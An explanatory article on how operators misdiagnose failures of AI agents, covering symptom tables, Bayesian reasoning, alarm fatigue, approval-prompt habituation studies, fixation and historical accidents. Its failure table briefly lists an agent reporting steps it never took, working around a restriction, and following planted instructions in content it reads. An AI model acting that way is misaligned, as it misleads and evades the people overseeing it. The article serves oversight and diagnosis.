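# Operator misdiagnosis of failures in deployed AI agent systems

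## What an operator sees when an agent fails

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools to read files, run commands, search the web or send messages. An operator is a person who supervises a running agent and can stop, restart, correct or reconfigure it. Operators include on-call engineers, developers using a coding agent in a terminal, and people working inside AI laboratories. When a run goes wrong, the operator rarely sees the fault itself and has to infer the cause from a symptom, such as silence, an error message or an odd action. Operator misdiagnosis means acting on a wrong belief about that cause.

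A wrong diagnosis does harm because the right response to one cause can make another worse. Restarting a crashed run can recover it, but restarting a run that is only slow discards the work it has done. Wider permissions help an agent that lacks access to a file it needs, but if the agent is following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, they let it do more damage.

### The path of a request

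Most agents run the same basic loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The operator types a task. The harness (the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and returns the results) adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and details of the local environment, such as the current folder. It then sends everything to the provider, the company whose servers run the model. The server arranges this into a final prompt, and the model generates its output in tokens, which are fragments of words. Providers may also run safeguards at this stage, which are filters or classifiers outside the model that can stop a request.

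The model outputs either a message for the operator or a tool call. The harness carries out each tool call, which may change files on the operator's machine or records in an outside system, then appends the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the provider. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The turn ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it, such as "I added the file you asked for". The loop, as Bolin describes it, does not check that the file exists.

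Writers use "harness" in wider and narrower senses, so two engineers who agree that "the harness failed" may mean different parts of the agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* splits an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and defines the harness as the instructions and guardrails. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word for everything around the model, including the tools.

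### One symptom, many causes

A fault almost anywhere on this path can produce a blank answer. *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a team's chat application that stalled on hard questions without returning any text. The stalled responses always came to exactly 2,048 output tokens, which showed that the model was using up a default token limit on its reasoning and had nothing left for the answer. The harness can also be at fault. According to *Stop reasons and fallback* in Anthropic's developer documentation, a harness that adds text straight after each tool result can lead Claude to end its turn with an empty response.

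The provider's server may reject the request. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case in the open-source project browser-use where rejected requests left the agent unable to respond. A safeguard block looks much the same from outside. The sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has 412 input tokens, zero output tokens and an empty answer. The model itself may also return nothing. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which users of Google's Gemini CLI reported this, often after a tool had loaded a large set of files.

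Operators may also be unable to tell why an agent has stopped responding. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the first version of the company's hosted agent service, which ran every component in one container, an isolated environment on a server. Engineers could watch a session only through its stream of events, where a bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and a dead container all looked identical. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held customers' data, so in practice the team could not debug stuck sessions.

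Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, describe the same problem for a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, the request may have been valid but the outside service down, or the service may have returned a malformed reply that the agent's side failed to check. They sorted 1,196 failure episodes from public GitHub reports, and 771 were failures in carrying out actions during a run, the category that includes failed tool calls. Of those, 61% came mainly from conditions outside the agent and 39% from the agent's own behaviour. These shares reflect only what people chose to report in public, so they are weak evidence of how often each cause occurs in deployed systems, but they are a reason not to assume that the model is at fault.

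The same cause can also produce different symptoms. Chen and colleagues collected 255 bugs that appear only when a particular model output is combined with a particular harness. The bugs came from two coding agents (Codex and Gemini CLI) and two frameworks for building agents (LangChain and CrewAI). One common trigger was a tool call with an unexpected argument. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such cases crashed. In Gemini CLI, which often returns the error to the model for another try, 13 of 29 became retry loops. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 put a raw error message in the output. An operator who switches between these products has to relearn what the symptoms mean.

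### Four different errors

The word "misdiagnosis" easily stretches to cover four errors that need different remedies.

An operator can miss a failure altogether and so never form a belief about its cause. Silent errors, in which the agent seems to run normally but the result is wrong, were the largest group of bugs that Chen and colleagues collected (108 of 255). In one, Codex had edited several files when its harness summarized the long conversation and left out the edits. Codex then made a new plan and waited for the user, which looks just like an ordinary pause.

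Misdiagnosis, in the strict sense, means naming the wrong cause. Even people who know the code have trouble settling on the cause of a failure. In 116 of the 255 reports, developers joined the discussion but did not take a position on where the fix belonged. In 19, users wanted a change to the harness while developers attributed the failure to the model. The study selected bugs that depend on both the harness and the model, so some disagreement was to be expected.

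An operator can also identify the right cause but misjudge how serious the failure is. One long Gemini CLI session failed with a message that the number of function responses must equal the number of function calls. The message was accurate, but it did not show that every later prompt in the session would fail the same way. An operator who understood it could still mistake the failure for a temporary error and keep entering prompts.

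Finally, an operator may judge both cause and severity correctly and still choose the wrong action. Anthropic warns that re-sending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. In the 17 cases where Li and colleagues could see how a fault was fixed, the location of the fix mostly matched the cause. Maintainers dealt with all ten external faults outside the agent, and with four of the seven agent faults in the agent itself. This pattern is to be expected, but the sample is too small to rely on.

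Distinguishing these errors matters for prevention because they have different causes. Frequent false alarms make operators miss failures, while fixation (keeping to a first diagnosis despite later evidence against it) makes a wrong diagnosis last longer. Better training in the causes of failures does not help when nobody notices the failure.

### Symptoms, causes and actions

| Symptom | Likely cause | What that cause calls for |
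|---|---|---|
| Silence | The model is still reasoning, or a tool is still running | Wait, and check whether the log is growing |
| | The harness is waiting for a process that will never finish | End the leftover process, then restart the harness |
| | The connection or the container has died | Read the saved record before starting anything again |
| | The agent is waiting for approval | Answer it |
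| Blank or cut-off answer | The output reached the token limit | Raise the limit or ask for the rest |
| | The context window (the most text the model can handle at once) is full | Treat the answer as incomplete and shorten the context |
| | A safeguard blocked the request | Review the request; use another model if the task is legitimate |
| | The model ended its turn early | Fix the message format, then send a new instruction to continue |
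| | The provider has a fault | Pause, then resend |
| "I can't do that" | The model refused | Clarify the task or give it to a person |
| | The agent lacks a permission | Decide whether it should have it |
| | A tool is missing or broken | Repair the tool |
| Reported success | The work is done | Check the result and accept it |
| | The agent described steps it never took | Compare its account with the tool-call record; redo the work |
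| | A tool reported success wrongly | Inspect the outside system directly |
| Unexpected action | The agent misread the task | Stop it and restate the task |
| | The harness or the command shell altered a valid instruction | Fix the software; rewording the task will not help |
| | Content the agent read contained planted instructions | Cut its access, keep the records, call security staff |
| | The agent worked around a restriction to finish its task | Stop it, keep the records, escalate |

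Labels can make these rows hard to tell apart. Anthropic's interface labels a stop by a safety classifier "refusal", though strictly a refusal is the model's own decision not to do what someone asked. The response also arrives with the standard HTTP success code, so monitoring that tracks only error rates will miss it.

### Diagnosis as a calculation

Choosing among the causes of a symptom is a problem in probability, and Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer:

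P(cause | symptom) = P(symptom | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(symptom)

P(cause) is the base rate, or prior, which is how often the cause occurs whatever the symptom. P(symptom | cause) is the chance of seeing the symptom when that cause is present. P(symptom) is the sum of P(symptom | cause) × P(cause) over all the candidate causes.

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of user-reported failures with open-source models, traced the great majority of 431 crashes to the user's environment or configuration rather than the model's core logic. Someone who runs such a model therefore has good reason to suspect the local setup first, but an operator who rents a model from a provider needs different starting assumptions.

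Suppose a blank answer comes back within two seconds. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Cause | Prior | Chance of this symptom | Product | Probability after the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider fault | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 19.7% |
| Safeguard block | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.240 | 78.7% |
| Token limit | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.6% |

The products add up to 0.305, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The safeguard block started out half as likely as a provider fault, but a fast blank answer is eight times as likely under a block as under a provider fault. The block therefore ends up four times as likely, at about 79%. The token limit becomes a very unlikely cause, since a model that uses up its allowance on reasoning normally takes longer than two seconds.

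The result depends heavily on the priors. During a known outage, the operator might start from priors of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the probability that the provider caused the same blank answer would then be about 75%. The calculation also assumes that the list of causes is complete. If the true cause is missing, such as a model that ended its turn early, all the probability goes to the wrong causes, and nothing in the result shows the error.

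The best response depends on how much working time each option could lose, as well as on the probability of each cause. The times in this example are again invented. Resending the request unchanged takes one minute and fixes a provider fault. If the cause is something else, the operator still has to spend two more minutes on the right remedy. Switching to another model takes two minutes and gets past a safeguard block. If there was no block, the run continues with a less suitable model, and correcting that brings the total to 12 minutes.

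| Action | Provider fault | Safeguard block | Token limit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend unchanged | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Switch model | 12 | 2 | 12 | 4.1 |
| Read the stop reason, then act | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Each expected cost is the sum of the row's costs, weighted by the probabilities after the symptom. Resending has a lower expected cost than switching, even though the cause it fixes has only a one-in-five chance of being the right one. Switching would be better if a needless switch took less than about five minutes. The best option is to spend half a minute reading the field in the provider's response that gives the reason the output stopped. Bayes' rule is useful mainly when the harness hides that field or the provider doesn't send it. Resending has a low cost here only because a blank answer contains no tool call. If a repeat might pay a supplier twice, the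 cost of resending in that case could outweigh all the other costs in the table.

### What separates agents from ordinary software

Much of what engineers know about diagnosing traditional software also applies to agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts traditional software, which gives the same output for the same input, with agents, which do not. Faults that depend on timing have always been an exception in traditional software, but an agent can vary on every run even when nothing is broken. This weakens the operator's favourite test, which is to change something and try again. For example, if a fault occurs in one run in three, a useless fix will still be followed by three clean runs in a row about 30% of the time.

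Errors also surface far from their origin. Huo and colleagues describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have been based on it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) likewise treats the visible symptom as the possible end of a cascade from a single failed step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical chain in which a tool error leads to faulty reasoning as the agent tries to recover, and then to an endless loop. An operator who responds to the loop by capping retries treats the symptom but leaves the tool broken. Failure attribution, the work of identifying which component or step caused a failed run, exists because the cause often isn't in the last few steps.

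The operator also sees the agent's own account of what happened. A programmer writes a conventional error message in advance for a condition the code can detect, but an agent composes its explanation on the spot, using the same model that may have just failed. In a Codex case from Chen and colleagues, the agent told the user it was continuing and would return results only once the work was complete. The turn had already ended, and the work never happened. An agent is about as likely to produce such a message when its run has stopped as when it is still working, so the message should barely change the operator's estimate of which is true. The harness's log of tool calls is better evidence because the model does not write it.

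## How people read alarms and hold on to a wrong diagnosis

Bayes' rule gives the belief an operator should hold after seeing a symptom, but it doesn't describe how people actually respond to alarms or how long they keep a first diagnosis. Psychologists had studied both in power stations, cockpits and laboratories for decades before anyone supervised an AI agent. Researchers have now tested some of the findings on people overseeing agents. Others, especially those on fixation, are still only assumed to apply to agent oversight.

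### Why most alarms can be false

Signal detection theory classifies outcomes by whether an alarm sounded and whether a real event occurred. During a real event, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When nothing is wrong, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real events that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off. People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher.

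An alarm sounds when a score, such as how unusual an agent's command looks, exceeds a threshold. Real events tend to score higher than harmless cases, but the two ranges overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more real events but also causes more false alarms. Only a score that better separates real events from harmless cases can reduce both missed events and false alarms.

The operator wants to know the chance that an alarm is true. Call the base rate of real events p, the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f. Real events with an alarm make up h × p of all cases, and harmless cases with an alarm make up f × (1 − p). The chance is the first as a share of both:

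P(real event | alarm) = (h × p) ÷ (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a monitor with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% checks 100,000 agent actions, of which 100 are dangerous. It flags 95 of the dangerous actions and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms are true. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of danger almost nineteenfold, but an operator who investigates will find nothing wrong about 98 times in 100. The absence of an alarm is far more reliable, since only 5 of the 94,910 unflagged actions are dangerous.

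A better hit rate would barely increase the share of alarms that are true. Even if the monitor caught every dangerous action, only 2% of its alarms would be true, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. The next table shows the effect of raising the same monitor's threshold, assuming that the scores of harmless and dangerous actions follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Alarms per 100,000 actions | Share of alarms that are true | Dangerous actions missed |
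|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5,090 | 1.9% | 5 |
| 1% | 83% | 1,082 | 7.7% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 158 | 37% | 42 |

At the strictest setting, most alarms are still false, and the monitor now misses 42 of the 100 dangerous actions. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that, even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds, it is often the case that few warnings are true.

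Figures from working alarm systems are in this range. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites 2023 numbers from the company Vectra AI, which says security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67% of them and report that 83% are false. It also cites hospital studies in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid. These numbers are second-hand and come from other fields, so they show what alarm systems can be like rather than what agent operators face.

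Which row of the table is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With these base rates, the threshold in the first row is best only if a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be right where a miss means a deleted production database. But the calculation is based on a fixed harm per false alarm, and the experiments on people suggest that the harm grows, because each false alarm affects how they treat the next alarm.

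### What false alarms do to people

Shlomo Breznitz studied the "cry wolf" effect by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. When he cancelled the threat and later repeated it, the second warning produced less fear than the first. In some experiments, three warnings came before the shock, and volunteers had three minutes in which they could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so acted right after the first warning. Breznitz used that finding to design another experiment, which tried to separate the effect on fear from the effect on protective behaviour. An operator's actions matter more than their fear, and someone who no longer feels alarmed may still follow a checklist.

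*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) examined how often people respond to alarms. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all or none. Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. In the example above, a matcher would answer about 95 of the 5,090 alarms, chosen more or less at random, and fewer than two of those would be true. The hit rate would fall from 95% for the monitor alone to about 2% for the monitor and the person together. If checking an alarm takes little effort and missing a real event does serious harm, the right policy is to check every alarm, however rarely one is true.

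An operator also has to decide how much to trust the absence of an alarm. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency not to act when none does. A perfectly rational person would adjust the two separately, complying less because of false alarms and relying less because of misses.

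Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people do this. They paid 32 students to keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms made only false alarms when it was wrong, and the other only missed failures. Students in these two groups knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

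| Alarm | Chance an alarm was true | Chance silence was right | Time to report a failure | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Sensitivity measures how well a person separates failures from normal readings, and a value of zero means guessing. The students with false alarms did worse than those with no alarm, while misses hurt performance less. When the miss-prone alarm did sound, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect alarm, so misses did not reduce compliance with the alarm.

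More surprisingly, false alarms damaged reliance as well as compliance. In the false-alarm group, silence was always correct, so the students had no reason to look at the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even while the alarm was silent, they kept the ball on target less well than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may erode trust in the whole system because people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss.

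Two features of the study's design limit what it implies for agents. The screen flashed green or red after every trial, so the students learned of every miss. An operator may never learn that an agent's monitor missed something, and would then keep trusting the absence of alarms when they shouldn't. The alarms in the study were also true 56% of the time, far more often than in the calculation above.

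### Approval prompts as alarms

Approval prompts put a coding agent's operator in a similar position. The harness pauses to ask for permission before a step, and the step is nearly always harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve most commands when most are safe.

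In a test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits the cry-wolf experiments, although tiredness could also cause it. The decline accounts for only a small part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts, or found the commands hard to read. They also had little at stake in a test environment, so the figure may overstate how often people approve such a command on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The company also reports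 that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may reject a plan for reasons of taste, but the contrast at least shows that the same users don't approve everything they are shown.

Users can also turn off the approval prompts that would alert them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, for example in "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. An operator can't judge such a request from the prompt alone, however carefully they read it.

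Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore not be evidence that the operator trusts the agent.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires. Each routine action sent for review uses up attention that a dangerous one may need later, so beyond some point sending more actions makes oversight less safe. This result comes from a simulation, not from observing people. The paper also reports that reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for risk agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Signal detection theory assumes that an event either was or wasn't real, but reviewers may disagree about whether an alarm over an agent's action was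 false.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

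The evidence that habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation is weaker than Yu and colleagues suggest. They had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, and all four main agents received updates during the period. They also give weight to the finding that reviewers whose approval rates rose most cut their comments most. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say than one who asks for corrections, so part of that link would appear even without habituation.

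### Watching instead of doing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes such apparent over-reliance as a recognized source of bad outcomes in many uses of decision software.

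In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its human supervisor gets, and the less prepared that person is when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same holds for AI agents. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment, but it usefully distinguishes loss of skill from loss of awareness of the current situation. Skill fades over months of disuse, while even a skilled developer can lose awareness within a single session by not following what the agent did in the past hour. Either loss leaves the operator with fewer possible causes in mind when a symptom appears.

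For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Some used passing tests as a shortcut, treating them as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. A passing test is good evidence about the behavior it covers but weak evidence about the rest.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how that shortcut fails. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied checks fail in two, and in the other two passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

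Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 79% of the failures they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence gave almost no warning of a failure. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Participants with more Python skill fixed more defects, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which fits Bainbridge's argument that a supervisor needs to know the work itself.

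In 34 of the study's 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In four other failures, participants recognized the defect but failed to fix it. In the remaining five, they had revealing evidence on the screen and misread it. Such evidence appeared in 35 cases overall, so in this setting failing to look for it was a much bigger problem than misreading it. However, the tasks were short and each defect was in a single function, whereas a run of 200 steps gives an operator many more ways to misread evidence.

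A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Better displays have not yet solved the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 technology workers, of an agent that operates a web browser. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right total.

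In the second study, participants used different summaries to judge finished answers. They identified 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the two summaries were tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The process often was reasonable, but the agent had made an error in carrying out one step.

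For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display. Participants found errors faster with it. Their overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% with the old display, but the group was too small for that difference to be meaningful. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement contributed, because the marks reflected the agent's own record even when it was wrong.

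### Fixation

In its review of research for nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists noticing a problem and understanding it as separate mental functions that fail for different reasons. The studies of agent users above are mostly about noticing. Fixation is a failure of understanding, since it begins after a person has noticed a problem and settled on an explanation.

Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three forms of fixation in 1990. In "this and nothing else", a person holds one explanation and fits every new sign into it. In "everything but that", the person jumps from one explanation or action to another without ever considering the right one. A colleague can mistake this for open-mindedness, because the person keeps trying new things. In "everything is OK", the person explains away the signs that there is a problem.

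Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies involving 23 experienced nuclear control-room crews. The crews caught about half of their own slips, such as operating the wrong control, but none of their wrong diagnoses. Those were discovered only when someone with a fresh view of the situation stepped in. One reason may be that a slip soon produces a result the crew did not intend, while people with a wrong diagnosis do what they intended and use the same diagnosis to interpret the result.

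None of the agent studies described here repeats this work. Their participants mostly judged finished output or single commands, and no study followed an operator through a failure that developed over an hour while evidence against the first diagnosis built up. The mechanism doesn't depend on reactors, so it's reasonable to expect fixation in people who supervise agents, but how common it is and how long it lasts are unknown. Agent operators have an advantage over a control-room crew because they can often pause the run and reread its log, but the agent may also give them explanations that support the wrong diagnosis.

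### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve should then have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

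A light on the control panel had gone out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve was shut. According to the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, the light showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, not whether the valve had closed. The crew also saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and concluded that the system held too much water. They had been trained to avoid filling the tank completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor was actually losing water, and cutting back the pumps made the loss worse.

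Other instruments contradicted them. Pressure was falling while the level in the pressurizer rose. The pipe downstream of the valve reached 285°F (141°C), and a plant procedure treated 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open. The crew discounted the reading, as people do with an alarm that has often been false, because a leaking valve had kept that pipe hot before the accident. More than 100 alarms also went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to distinguish the important ones. The leak ended when the crew closed a backup valve, after a supervisor from the next shift had arrived and looked at the readings afresh. By then, severe damage to the core had begun.

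Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a small-scale case of the same confusion between a command and its result. A participant believed an agent's log that listed three items as added to a food order, although the cart in the browser held only two.

### Helios Airways Flight 522, 2005

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens with 121 people aboard. Greek investigators found that an engineer had left the cabin pressure switch on manual after a test, and that the pilots had missed this in their checks. The cabin did not pressurize as the aircraft climbed.

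At about 12,000 feet a horn sounded. On this aircraft the same horn warned of an incorrect take-off setup on the ground and of low cabin pressure in the air. The pilots appear to have taken it for the take-off warning. They disconnected the autopilot and moved the throttles, which suits that warning, and the captain radioed the company to report a take-off warning. They kept climbing when they should have put on oxygen masks and stopped the climb.

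Pilots are more likely to have heard this horn as a take-off warning than as a pressure warning, so the crew's first guess followed a base rate. That base rate did not apply in flight, when the take-off warning could not sound. The crew also overlooked the position of the pressure switch and a light showing that the oxygen masks in the cabin had dropped. An engineer on the ground later recalled asking whether the pressure panel was set to automatic. The captain replied by asking about the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment, whose warning lights had also come on because of the thin air.

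Fixation is only part of the explanation. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, and would have made the pilots steadily less able to revise their belief. They lost consciousness, and the aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing everyone aboard.

### Kegworth, 1989

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London toward Belfast when a fan blade broke in the left engine. The pilots felt heavy vibration and smelled smoke. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the captain thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin and inferred that the right engine was at fault. That inference would have been fairly reliable on other aircraft he had flown, but on this one the left engine also supplied air to the cabin.

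The pilots throttled back the right engine, and the smell and shuddering eased. They took this as confirmation that the right engine was at fault and shut it down. The improvement was a coincidence. They had also disconnected the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, so it stopped feeding more fuel to the damaged left engine. That engine then ran fairly smoothly at reduced power for most of the descent.

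The captain did not look at the left engine's vibration gauge, which had stayed at its maximum for several minutes, because he had learned on older aircraft that such gauges were unreliable. Passengers and cabin crew had seen flames from the left engine, but none of them told the pilots when the captain announced trouble with the right one. The captain began to review the indications, which might have exposed the mistake, but a radio call interrupted him and he never resumed. The left engine failed on the final approach, and the aircraft hit a motorway embankment near the village of Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people aboard.

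Both pilots had looked for a result, and what they saw supported the wrong diagnosis. An operator who restarts an agent and sees it recover can be misled in the same way, because a fault at the provider may have cleared in the same minute.

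## Timeouts: slow, stuck, crashed or already finished

When an agent goes quiet, the operator may know only how long it has been silent. A timeout means that a set waiting period ended without a reply, and it doesn't show what happened to the request. The request may have been lost, or the server may have crashed or still be working. The server may also have finished the job and lost only the reply, in which case a restart will repeat the job.

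### Why silence is ambiguous

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) studies networks with no limit on how long a message or a computing step can take. One program there can't tell whether another has stopped or is just very slow, because a long enough delay produces the same silence as a crash. The paper proves that if even one program may crash, no procedure can guarantee that the rest will ever agree on a yes-or-no value. The proof starts from a state in which both answers are still possible and shows that an unlucky order of messages can always lead to another such state, so the group can stay undecided forever.

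The theorem is about agreement between programs, not about a person deciding whether to restart one, and it doesn't make timeouts useless. Fischer and colleagues left clocks out of their model and wrote that more realistic timing assumptions might make the problem solvable in practice. Operators usually make such an assumption, for example that a certain tool never takes more than a minute, and any conclusion they draw from a missing response is only as reliable as that assumption.

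Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), asked what programs can achieve with a failure detector that makes mistakes. A failure detector keeps a list of programs that it suspects have crashed. It is complete if every crashed program eventually gets onto the list, and accurate to the extent that working programs stay off it. Either property is easy to get alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every program or accurate by suspecting none.

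In one design they describe, each program regularly sends an "is alive" message, or heartbeat. If a heartbeat is late, the detector suspects that the sender has crashed. If the heartbeat then arrives, the detector drops the suspicion and lengthens that sender's timeout.

Chandra and Toueg also designed their procedures so that a false suspicion can delay a result but can't make it wrong. Many agent setups lack that protection, because a false suspicion leads to a restart that repeats an action. The Isis system instead made a false suspicion true by forcing the suspected program to crash. An operator does much the same by ending the old run before starting a new one. That stops two copies of the agent from working at once, but it can't cancel a payment request that the old run has already sent.

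### Choosing a waiting time

Suppose 99.5% of an agent's tool calls succeed, but 2% of those successes arrive after the time limit. The other 0.5% of calls crash and also time out. Late successes are then 0.995 × 0.02 = 1.99% of all calls, and timeouts are 1.99% + 0.5% = 2.49%. In about 80% of timeouts (1.99 / 2.49), the job has therefore finished or soon will. This happens because successful calls vastly outnumber crashes, the same base-rate effect that makes most alarms false.

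A longer limit improves accuracy, but the operator learns of real crashes later. The next table gives illustrative figures for 100,000 calls, assuming that the share of successes arriving late falls to 0.5% with a one-minute limit and 0.1% with a five-minute limit.

| Time limit | Late successes | Crashes | Timeouts that hide a completed job | Time spent waiting on crashed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
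| 30 seconds | 1,990 | 500 | 80% | 4.2 hours |
| 1 minute | 498 | 500 | 50% | 8.3 hours |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 500 | 17% | 42 hours |

The best limit depends on what the harness does when the timeout expires. Thirty seconds may be fine if the harness only shows a warning, but if it pays a supplier again, even the limit in the bottom row is far too risky.

Harnesses also differ in what they do when a command reaches its time limit. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested how eight harnesses run shell commands. After 120 seconds, Claude Code moves a command to the background, where it keeps running, while OpenCode ends it. Mini-SWE-agent ends commands after 30 seconds, and three harnesses set no limit. An operator who reads "timed out" therefore has to know how that harness handles timeouts to tell whether the command is still running.

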